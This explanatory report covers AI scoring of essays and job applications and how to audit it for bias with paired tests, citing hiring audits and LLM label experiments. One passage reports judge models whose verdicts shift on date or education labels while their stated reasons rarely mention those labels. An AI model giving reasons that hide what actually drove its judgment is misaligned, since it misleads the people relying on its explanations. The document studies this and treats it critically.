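# Automated grading of essays and job applications when models can see applicant background

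## How automated scoring works and what it can see about a person

Automated scoring uses software, here called a scorer, to grade, rank, or pass and fail essays or job applications. Examining bodies have used scorers on essays for years, including in the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language, and employers use them to shortlist applicants from large pools. Many newer scorers rely on a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text that can also follow written instructions, such as to mark an essay out of five.

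The result should depend on the work. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, January 2026), a working paper published by England's exams regulator Ofqual, quotes Ofqual's rule that examiners must apply their criteria consistently "regardless of the identity of the Assessor, Learner or Centre". US employers may not base decisions on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability or genetic information, the protected traits listed in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024).

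Essays and applications usually come with cues, which are details about the person or the origin of the work that the scorer can see, such as a date, a name or a school. Some cues state a protected trait outright. Others are proxies, details that correlate with a protected trait without stating it, as graduation year does with age.

### How widely employers and schools use it

SHRM, the US association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in HR departments that had adopted AI and 27% reported AI in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) The recruiting figure includes interview scheduling and job advertising, so the share of employers that use AI to score candidates is presumably lower. But 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in HR, and organisations of that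 size receive the most applications. The popular claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, which Wilson and Caliskan repeat, counts any kind of AI assistance, so it is weak evidence of how many use AI to score people.

Only a minority of teachers use AI to grade work. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of 545 US schoolteachers had used AI for some part of their work, and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed. In the OECD's 2024 international teacher survey, about a third of teachers used AI for work, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, or about 8% of the total. The surveys cover different countries, so the two figures don't show a trend. Use is lower still in college admissions. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than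 5% of responding colleges used AI to review written application materials in the 2024–25 cycle, though 16% were considering automatic scoring.

A few large systems, however, score a great many essays. Texas first runs every English-language written answer in its state school tests through an automated engine, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), and The Texas Tribune described the engine as still in use in September 2026. Ofqual's rules in England are stricter and do not allow AI to be the only marker of a regulated qualification.

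### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer applies a rule that a person wrote down. Williamson's example is a science question with the one-word answer "oxygen". A response gets one mark if it contains the word and zero if it doesn't; the examiners only have to decide which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. In hiring, the equivalent is the screening questionnaire. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes questionnaires that filter out applicants without a driving licence or rank people higher for years of experience. A fixed rule can use a cue only if somebody wrote it in, so anyone with access to the rule can check for the cue, and may well find it. When the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited recruitment tools in 2024, it found some with a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates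 with certain protected characteristics.

Other scorers get their rule from past decisions. Developers collect essays that people have already marked and turn each one into features, which are measurable properties such as length or range of vocabulary. They then fit a model that predicts the human mark from these features, and use it to predict marks for new essays. In the most transparent version, each feature has a weight that an expert can read. In a deep neural network, the software builds its own features, and even experts cannot follow how it combines them. Williamson points out that designers may include a feature like length, which earns no credit under the mark scheme, only because it brings the predictions closer to the human marks.

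Models that score job applications are trained on past hiring outcomes instead of marks. The recruitment software company Eightfold sells one called Match Score, which takes a résumé and a vacancy and returns a number from 1 to 5. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a test by Eightfold's own staff, also mentions the best-known failure of the approach, a résumé ranker at Amazon that came to light in 2018. It had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The training data reflects whatever influenced past hiring decisions, so a model that predicts those decisions well will tend to reproduce those influences.

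Ranking by text similarity needs no past decisions about the vacancy. An embedding model converts a whole document into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The software computes one embedding **a** for the job description and one embedding **b** for each résumé, and compares them by their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

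The value approaches 1 as the two lists get closer to pointing in the same direction. The system uses this value to rank résumés against a job description, and the recruiter takes the top portion. Wilson and Caliskan built such a system from three openly available embedding models from 2023 and 2024. To check that it worked, they compared scores across occupations and found that résumés from the right occupation scored on average 0.0437 higher than résumés from a different one, a fairly narrow margin. The embedding covers everything in the document, including a name at the top. Marking software uses a similar method, mostly for short answers, by finding an answer that a human has already marked and that closely matches the new one.

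An LLM with a prompt needs no training on human marks. It receives the essay and the mark scheme, or the résumé and the job posting, and returns a score, usually with some written reasoning. Eightfold's researchers tested general-purpose LLMs this way, using a prompt that told the model to act as a neutral evaluator, listed six criteria (including skills, seniority and educational background) and asked for step-by-step reasons. An LLM can also rank candidates against one another. The prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026), a research system for matching résumés to jobs, tells the model to act as an expert technical recruiter, analyse each résumé and then put the batch in order. The same model can be used for any essay question or vacancy. The drawbacks, in Williamson's comparison, are that the same response may not get the same mark twice and that nobody outside the model's developer controls what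 it learned from.

Real products combine these methods. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an earlier résumé scorer that uses rules to extract names, phone numbers and years of experience, uses embeddings to compare skills, and adds the results into one weighted score.

### One essay and one application

When a Texas eighth-grader types an essay in the state reading test, an automated engine scores it first. Before test day, educators agree on scores for trial answers under a five-point rubric, with up to three points for developing and organising ideas and two for language conventions. The contractor's engine then trains on trial answers and their human scores. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a sample of 3,000 responses, each of which had gone through two rounds of human scoring. With each score, the engine calculates a confidence value, an estimate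 of how likely a human would be to give the same score. If the value is low, or the essay triggers one of several flags for unusual responses, a trained person scores it and that score stands. At least a quarter of responses go to people in any case.

In describing how the engine was trained, the agency mentions answers and scores but no pupil records, so the most obvious way for a pupil's background to reach the engine is through the text. One of the flags picks out answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training answers, and a pupil who mixes in words from another language could trigger it. The pupil's background would then affect who marks the essay, whether or not it affected the mark. Williamson warns that LLMs used to transcribe handwritten scripts can swap an unusual word for a common one or silently correct an error, in which case the scorer receives a slightly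 different essay from the one the pupil wrote.

Admissions essays can reveal more about a person. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one human and one LLM-based reviewer now score each essay there on a 12-point scale, and a second human steps in if their scores differ by more than two points. The university developed the AI reader from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, Fortune (2025) reported. Applicants often write about their own lives, so the text being scored may mention a home town, a parent's job or the language spoken at home. At least half of the colleges in Bloem and colleagues' survey also gave some weight to contextual data on applicants' backgrounds in holistic review, and if a college gave an LLM the same file as its human readers, the LLM would receive that data too.

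A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot may do the same thing without thinking about it. The pupil's name is in the header and perhaps in the file name, and the teacher may add that the pupil is new to English. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman's report on a Gallup survey from early 2026, found that 58% of US public-school teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Most of them are left to decide for themselves whether to remove the name first.

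A job application usually starts with a form, whose fields give the most direct cues about the applicant, such as a date of birth, a nationality, or a yes or no about a work permit. A fixed rule may decide the application from these answers alone. Otherwise the résumé goes to a parser, software that extracts the text and sorts it into sections. Eightfold's parser deletes the name, location and phone number and passes on skills, experience and education. The scorer receives this masked résumé with the job description and returns a score. In the company's test, applicants who scored at or above the median counted as selected.

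Developers disagree about how much to remove. In the recruiting data behind *ConFit v3*, college and company names were also removed or replaced with numeric codes. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) collected 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site and removed the university and faculty fields. The file names were anonymised only afterwards, when they turned out to contain the names of the companies applicants were aiming for. File metadata (the file's name, author field and dates) is easy to overlook because masking normally works on the text.

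Some tools instead infer background details that the applicant never gave. The ICO's auditors found products that estimated gender and ethnicity from the application, or from the name alone, often without the candidate's knowledge. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate even for their supposed purpose of monitoring bias.

### How background changes a score, and when it doesn't

The simplest case is a stated cue, such as a date of birth on a form. If the model gives a lower score because of it, a paired test has a good chance of exposing the difference by scoring the same work twice with only the cue changed.

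Proxies are harder to handle because they tend to carry legitimate information along with the trait. Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages in a CV can correlate heavily with certain migration backgrounds. The employer might need someone who speaks one of those languages, though a name has no bearing on the job. Length of experience is also relevant to the job, but it is a decent guide to a candidate's age. In its prompt, Eightfold asks the LLM to consider how long the candidate has held relevant roles. It also forbids the LLM from judging people on protected attributes and lists seven of them, from nationality to race, but not age.

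A model might also infer background from writing style, even when the text contains no name, date or school. Spelling conventions, idioms and errors typical of speakers of a particular first language can all hint at a writer's background, and an LLM's training text contains many associations between ways of writing and kinds of writer. The effect of these inferences on scores is hard to isolate, because changing an essay's style changes the essay, and style is part of what is being graded. Two of the five points in the Texas rubric are for language conventions. If a second-language writer loses one of those points, the cause may be an inference about the writer or just the errors.

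Scores can also differ between groups when the scorer uses no direct or indirect cue to a person's group. Suppose a warehouse requires a forklift licence and fewer women than men in the area hold one. A rule that checks only for the licence will pass fewer women.

The distinction can be hard to draw with real data. Anzenberg and colleagues at Eightfold ran about 10,000 masked résumé–job pairs from 2023 and 2024 through the company's own model, Match Score, and nine LLMs. None of the models received the candidate's race, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American ones. That is an adverse impact ratio (one group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group) of 0.77, and a ratio below 0.8 is the customary warning sign. GPT-4o may have picked up proxies that survived the masking, or the groups may have applied for different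 jobs or had experience that matched the postings more or less closely. Eightfold had a commercial interest in the comparison, but Match Score's ratio stayed at 0.957 or above across racial groups on the same résumés. A gap as large as GPT-4o's was therefore avoidable, though this doesn't show what caused it in the LLMs.

Two concepts from US discrimination law apply here. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, as a scorer would if it took points off for a stated nationality. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The forklift rule would qualify if the job involved no forklifts. Proxies and inferences from style are harder to classify. A graduation year, for example, may have lowered a score as a sign of age or as a sign of outdated training, and no one can tell which from the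 score alone.

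## How to measure whether a background detail changed a score

The paired test comes from economists who wanted to know whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently. Employment statistics couldn't settle the question, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and these could explain any gap between the groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly chose one of each to carry a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh.

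Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The names were assigned to résumés at random, so the 3.2 percentage-point gap must come from the names. A white name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. They contacted applicants 0.6 percentage points less often when graduation dates implied an age over 40. Men and women had equal contact rates on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

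The two racial gaps, 3.2 and 2.1 points, are the usual human baselines for audits of models. The 2.1-point gap may not reflect only human decisions, since the applications went through company web portals and software may have handled some of them. But the gaps varied little between the outside firms that provide those portals, and Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that screening algorithms did not drive the differences between companies.

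### From employers to models

In both experiments, the researchers couldn't send an employer the same résumé under two names because the employer would have noticed, so they compared different résumés and relied on randomisation to even out the differences. An auditor can send a model the same application under both names, using separate requests so that the first answer doesn't affect the second.

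The auditor makes two copies of each application or essay. The copies differ only in the background detail being tested and in anything that would contradict it (a new first name may need new pronouns). The scorer receives each copy separately, with the same prompt and settings. If it returns a number, the auditor uses a cut-off to convert it to a pass or a fail. The auditor then counts the pairs in which both copies, one copy or neither passed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed this procedure in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, with 24,024 pairs for each of fourteen models.

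When a system ranks applicants, the cut-off is the end of the shortlist. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, check whether changing a cue moves a candidate across that cut-off and how many places the candidate moves. The two measures can give different results: in their demonstration, with 100 base candidates and five vacancies, shortlists stayed within tolerance for every cue they tried, but the result for movement in rank was borderline.

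### A worked example

Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 applications with cue A and again with cue B, and gets these counts:

| | Pass with B | Fail with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass with A** | 455 | 45 | 500 |
| **Fail with A** | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| **Total** | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 50% with cue A and 47% with cue B. In 60 pairs, or 6%, the two copies got different decisions. Each of these is a flip. Of the flips, 45 favour A and 15 favour B, and the difference as a share of all pairs is the net shift:

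(45 − 15) / 1,000 = 0.03, or 3 points

The net shift always equals the difference between the two pass rates, because the 455 applications that pass both ways count equally towards each.

Could 45 against 15 be luck? If the cue made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks for this using only the flips. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

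(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|45 − 15| − 1)² / 60 = 14.0

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance about one time in twenty, and a value of 14.0 or more about twice in 10,000, so the cue almost certainly changed decisions.

The adverse impact ratio for the same data is 0.47 / 0.50 = 0.94, above the customary warning line of 0.8. An auditor who calculated only the ratio would miss the net loss of 30 passes that cue B caused. Among the human baselines, Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, but those of Kline and colleagues give 0.92. The second ratio raises no warning, even though a gap like theirs is practically impossible by chance in a sample of that size. The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the scorer is. A 3-point drop gives 0.94 if the pass rate starts at 50%, but 0.70 if it starts at 10%.

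### How many pairs are enough

A net shift is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of pairs and on how often decisions flip. For a net shift *d*, a flip share *f* and *n* pairs, the standard error is

√((*f* − *d*²) / *n*)

This comes from giving each pair a value of +1 if it flips in favour of A, −1 if it flips in favour of B and 0 if it doesn't flip. The average of these values is *d* and the average of their squares is *f*, so their variance is *f* − *d*². In the example, the standard error is √((0.06 − 0.0009) / 1,000), or 0.77 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points.

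Pairing makes this precision possible. If the auditor had given cue A to 1,000 applicants and cue B to 1,000 different ones, and the pass rates had been the same, the standard error of the gap would have been 2.2 points, too large to distinguish a 3-point gap from zero.

Small audits have less power to detect a shift than they appear to. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs flip, seven one way and three the other, for a net shift of 4 points. The standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0016) / 100), or 3.1 points, and the confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +10 points, so the auditor can't distinguish the shift from zero. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is only 0.9. The exact version of the test gives a probability of 0.34. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-*p*" version because the exact test is too cautious,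 but that still gives 0.23, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. At this flip rate, an auditor would need nearly 500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point shift.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. An auditor who tries twenty pairs of names on one essay learns much more about that essay than about essays in general. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, so they treated each posting as one unit when calculating their margins of error.

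### Flips that happen anyway

An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so some flips have nothing to do with the cue. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened when LLM agents made medical decisions about invented patients, such as whether to admit them. They ran each case ten times without changing it. For their main model, the decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, and across six models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Models that grade essays or résumés may well be more consistent, but a flip rate of 6% is hard to interpret until the auditor has rerun some unchanged applications.

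Auditors often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this eliminated disagreement between repeated runs for three of the four models they ran on their own machines. A model they reached through an outside provider still gave different answers to the same input.

They also worked out how little a real effect adds to the flip rate. Suppose an application passes with probability *p* under cue A and *q* under cue B. Then the chance of a flip is

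*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

Half the part in square brackets is the average rate at which a version's result changes on a rerun. The cue adds only the squared term. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, a large effect by the standards of these audits, the flip rate between versions is 50%, compared with 49% from noise alone. So finding no more flips between versions than between reruns does not show that the cue is harmless.

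The direction of the flips is much more informative than their number. Noise alone should produce about as many flips one way as the other, so McNemar's test works even with a single run of each version. But the test misses a cue that helps some applicants and hurts as many others, because the net shift is zero. The average gender gap in the experiment by Kline and colleagues was similarly close to zero. Finding effects that cancel out this way takes repeated runs of both versions of each application, or separate results for each kind of job.

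### Real applications to a Texas school district

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) calculated adverse impact ratios and ran a paired test on the same set of applications. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. The LLM received each résumé and transcript with a job description, wrote a short summary of the candidate and gave ratings from 1 to 5, ending with a rating for whether to hire. As far as the researchers knew, the district was not using algorithms to assess anyone.

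Gaebler and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate real applicants and compared the ratings across groups. The result depended on the cut-off. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants; if a 4 was enough, white applicants did better; and at 3 the groups were nearly level. The margins of error were wide because the groups were small. About 10% of the applicants were Hispanic and 39% white, or roughly 80 and 312 people. If a fifth of each group got the top rating, that would be only 16 Hispanic applicants, and chance alone could put the ratio of the two groups' pass rates anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.6. A larger pool would have narrowed that range, but it would not have shown whether one group's applicants were better qualified.

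The paired test removes that second problem. The researchers made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They replaced the college with one of three comparable Texas universities and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. As a check, they asked the models for the race and gender of the invented applicants. Most answers matched the intended ones, though some of the weaker models often gave no usable answer.

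The audit covered eleven models available in July 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the models slightly favoured women over men and non-white applicants over white ones. Gaebler and colleagues report that this changed hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs. Ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point between runs, but averaging more than 6,000 ratings per model evened this out. The pattern also held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, though they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

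Mixtral 8x7B failed to return a usable rating about a quarter of the time, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. Audits commonly discard failed answers, but in a working system an applicant whose rating can't be read might drop out of the process. Audits should therefore count failures separately for each version of the cue.

### Whether the scorer recognises the better candidate

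A scorer can pass a paired test and still be useless, since one that assigned scores at random would show no net shift for any cue. When changing a cue flips a decision, the test also doesn't show which decision was right. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out that a flip may correct a mistake as easily as introduce one.

To check whether a scorer ranks better candidates higher, an auditor has to know who is better, and past hiring decisions are a poor guide because they may be biased. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés whose correct ranking they knew. They collected 186 job descriptions and had an LLM write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. The LLM then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications,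 and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The model under test saw two résumés and could choose either or abstain.

A second test paired a résumé with a reworded copy that listed the same qualifications. The two résumés carried different signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular group. The right answer was to abstain. The table gives results for six of the nine models. Where it gives two figures, the first is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the second is for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

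| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Abstained on equal candidates (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 98%, 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% | 96% |
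| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 73%, 81% | 18% |

The last column needs to be read with the others, because a model that always abstained would score 100% in it. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal candidates, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the software engineering pairs where one candidate was better. For most of the models, the great majority of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, which are less harmful than choosing the weaker candidate as long as a person then looks at the pair.

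A model that picks one of two equal candidates instead of abstaining may have reacted to the rewording or picked at random. Its choices are evidence of bias if they tend to favour one group. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose, GPT-5 split its choices almost evenly between groups, while some of the others leaned towards women and Black candidates.

The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would presumably score higher. But the résumés were tidy and written by an LLM, and the share of correct choices fell by 9 points on average with anonymised real résumés from an online forum. The column for candidates one qualification apart is probably the most relevant to a competitive vacancy, where many applicants are close to the cut-off.

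### What a paired test misses

Most audits change one cue at a time, but a cue's effect can depend on the others. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. A test of race that pooled men and women could understate or miss the disadvantage for Black men. Testing every combination soon takes many model runs, since five cues with two versions each require 32 copies of every application.

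The test also covers only the cue that the auditor changed. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes names before scoring. Such a system would pass a test that changes only names, even if proxies for the applicant's background elsewhere in the application affected the score.

To keep the comparison clean, the fourteen-model audit gave each model a prompt of only a few lines, turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, and allowed a one-word answer. An employer's prompt would probably be longer and ask for reasons, which may change how a model responds to the same cue.

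A finished product differs from a laboratory test in more than its prompt. It may have a parser that removes the name (as Eightfold's does), a cut-off that moves with the number of applicants, and a recruiter who reads only the first page of results. Its developer may also replace the underlying model between audits. A result for GPT-4o on its own is therefore only a rough guide to a product built on it. An outside auditor can test all these parts together by sending fictitious applications through the live product, as Kline and colleagues did with company portals. But no employer can receive the same application twice, so the auditor needs far more applications for the same precision. Kline and colleagues also caution that the audit can miss bias that appears only later in hiring or among applicants whose qualifications differ from the invented ones.

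## Dates and age

Pupils date their essays, a résumé may list a dozen dates, and some application forms ask for a date of birth. A date can describe the work, such as when someone wrote it, or the person, such as when they were born, and either may affect the score.

In *The Silent Judge*, a research group at Sharif University of Technology in Iran asked two LLMs to choose the better of two texts, each with an invented label giving either its year or its source (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). The group then ran the experiment on six models in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, adding labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). Choosing the better of two texts is close enough to marking for the results to be relevant, although the texts weren't school essays or job applications.

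### How the label experiments worked

The researchers drew 100 pairs of texts from each of two public collections, ELI5 and LitBench. ELI5 contains long answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and LitBench contains short stories written in response to prompts. Both texts in a pair answer the same question or prompt.

The researchers instructed the model to act as an expert evaluator, read both texts and pick the better one overall, "considering correctness and clarity". It had to return the number of its choice and a brief reason. Two sentences below the texts labelled each with a date, for example that Response 1 "was written recently (in 2025)" and that Response 2 "was written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels, kept everything else the same and asked again, with the temperature at zero.

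Both papers report two measures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the model's reasons that mention the label. The main text of both papers defines the verdict shift rate as the share of pairs in which the verdict changes when the labels are swapped. According to the captions, however, the tables show a net shift, which is the rate at which the model chose the first text under one labelling minus the rate under the other.

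GPT-4o's result for dates on the factual answers shows the difference. With the first answer labelled 2025 and the second 1950, the model chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The net shift towards the newer label is

72 − 42 = 30 points

In the swapped version, the other 58% of choices went to the second answer, which had the 2025 label. So the answer with the newer label was chosen in 72 + 58 = 130 of 200 judgements, or 65%. A preference for whichever answer comes first can't explain this, because it would raise the first answer's rate equally in both versions.

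The two rates don't determine how many verdicts flipped. At least 30 of the 100 did, and as many as 86 could have, with 58 flipping towards the newer label and 28 away from it. McNemar's statistic would be 28.0 with 30 flips and 9.8 with 86. Both are far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the date almost certainly mattered.

Smaller shifts in these experiments need more caution. With 100 pairs, a net shift of five points can't pass McNemar's test even if every flip goes the same way, since (5 − 1)² / 5 is only 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model in the first study, had a 16-point date shift on the factual answers but 4 points on the stories (77% against 73%), which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

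The labels also always contrasted 2025 with 1950, so the design can't separate a reward for the newer date from a penalty for the older one. The gap is extreme, since no two real job applicants would submit documents dated 75 years apart.

### Author age, education and the other labels

The second study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. They date from 2024 and 2025, and some were small or cheap even then, so current models may behave differently. The table gives the net shifts on the stories, in points, for five of the six models. A positive number means the model favoured the label named first.

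| Model | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Old over young author | Human over LLM author | Black over white author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 74 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 29 | 25 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Gemma 3 had shifts of 31 points for the date, 35 for education and 45 for source. A label's share of the wins is 50% plus half the net shift. With Qwen3, a story labelled as written by an educated author therefore won 87% of the time, whichever of the two stories it was, so the writing itself had very little influence on the result.

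The models preferred newer texts but older authors, for both factual answers and stories. The researchers labeled each author only as "old" or "young", without giving an age, and suggest that the models treated seniority as a sign of credibility. An "old" author might be a 50-year-old with decades of practice, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would treat a 62-year-old applicant.

GPT-4o's largest shift by source was 18 points, in favour of a factual answer from an expert over one of unknown origin. Marioriyad and colleagues rank the sources in the order expert, human, LLM and unknown. The expert's place at the top is well supported, but GPT-4o's preferences among the other three on the factual answers were only 4 to 7 points, too small for 100 pairs to establish much.

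Gender and ethnicity made little difference. The shifts for gender ranged from 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men. Those for ethnicity ranged from 3 points in favour of white authors to 8 in favour of Black authors. Neither had a consistent direction across the two collections. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the models were effectively insensitive to both. The data rule out effects as large as those for education, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out effects the size of the human baselines, which are 2 to 3 points.

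The models rarely mentioned the labels in their reasons. In the first study, neither model mentioned them in any condition, and the reasons cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. In the second, the models mentioned the labels in an average of 10% of their reasons on the factual answers and 2% on the stories. Most of these mentions came from Gemma 3 and Qwen3. On the factual answers, they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively, and education in 58% and 76%. The other four models never mentioned the date. On the stories, Gemma 3 never mentioned the date and Qwen3 did so in only 5% of its reasons, though the date still moved both models' verdicts by around 30 points. No model mentioned an author's age when judging a story.

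The models also mentioned details that had little or no net effect. On the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, with a net shift of 3 points, and Gemma 3 mentioned it in 25%, with no net shift. A manager who read only the reasons would have worried about ethnicity and missed the effect of the date on the stories. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, so some of the omissions may be due to lack of space.

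### When a date is a fair reason

A model's preference for a newer factual answer may be reasonable. Medical advice from 1950 is often wrong, and a reader who can't check an answer might sensibly use its date as evidence. Correctness was also part of the instructions.

This defence is stronger for some questions than others. Advice on treating stomach ulcers goes out of date, but an explanation of why the sky is blue doesn't. Even when an answer is outdated, an LLM should often be able to tell from the text itself, and if nothing in it is outdated, the year gives little reason to mark it down. All the factual answers in the experiment also came from Reddit, which didn't exist in 1950, so a careful judge might have doubted the label.

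Some results fit the idea that the models used the date as evidence of accuracy. For five of the six models in the larger study, the date shift was bigger on the factual answers than on the stories. GPT-4o's shift was 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, and Llama 3's was 37 and 14. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which had a 71-point shift on the stories.

This defence mostly fails for fiction, because a story has no facts to go out of date. One could argue that an old story deserves less credit for an idea that has since become familiar, or more for using it first, but neither argument is about which story is better to read. A 16-point shift for fiction looks like bias, and a 71-point shift certainly does.

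Recency can be a legitimate criterion in search engines, and LLMs appear to apply it without being asked. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), seven models ranked passages by relevance to a query, with and without an invented publication date on each. All seven moved newer-dated passages up. Qwen2.5 72B shifted least, making the top half of the list newer by an average of 0.32 and 0.40 years in two standard test collections. Llama 3 8B shifted most, by 1.04 and 1.25 years. In head-to-head comparisons, a date alone could reverse which passage a model judged more relevant.

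In an exam, a date on the script should carry no information, since everyone sat the paper on the same day. In a job application, an employer can fairly consider that a first-aid certificate from 2009 has probably lapsed. A degree from 1989 is still valid, but the date also shows roughly how old the applicant is.

### The iTutorGroup case

The clearest documented case of software rejecting people for their age involved programmed age limits, not machine learning. iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. According to the EEOC (2023), the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged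 60 or older, and had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. When it sued, the EEOC dated the programming to 2020.

The settlement words the thresholds slightly differently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) describes an allegation that the software rejected women "over the age of 55" and men "over the age of 60". The difference matters only for women who were exactly 55 and men who were exactly 60. Under either wording, the alleged rule also treated the sexes differently, since it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman but not a 57-year-old man.

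One applicant reportedly exposed the rule by applying twice. According to a summary of the EEOC's complaint in HR Dive, a trade publication, she was rejected immediately when she applied with her real date of birth. About a day later, she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and was offered an interview. This single paired test was persuasive because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. One pair would prove much less with an LLM, whose answers can vary between runs.

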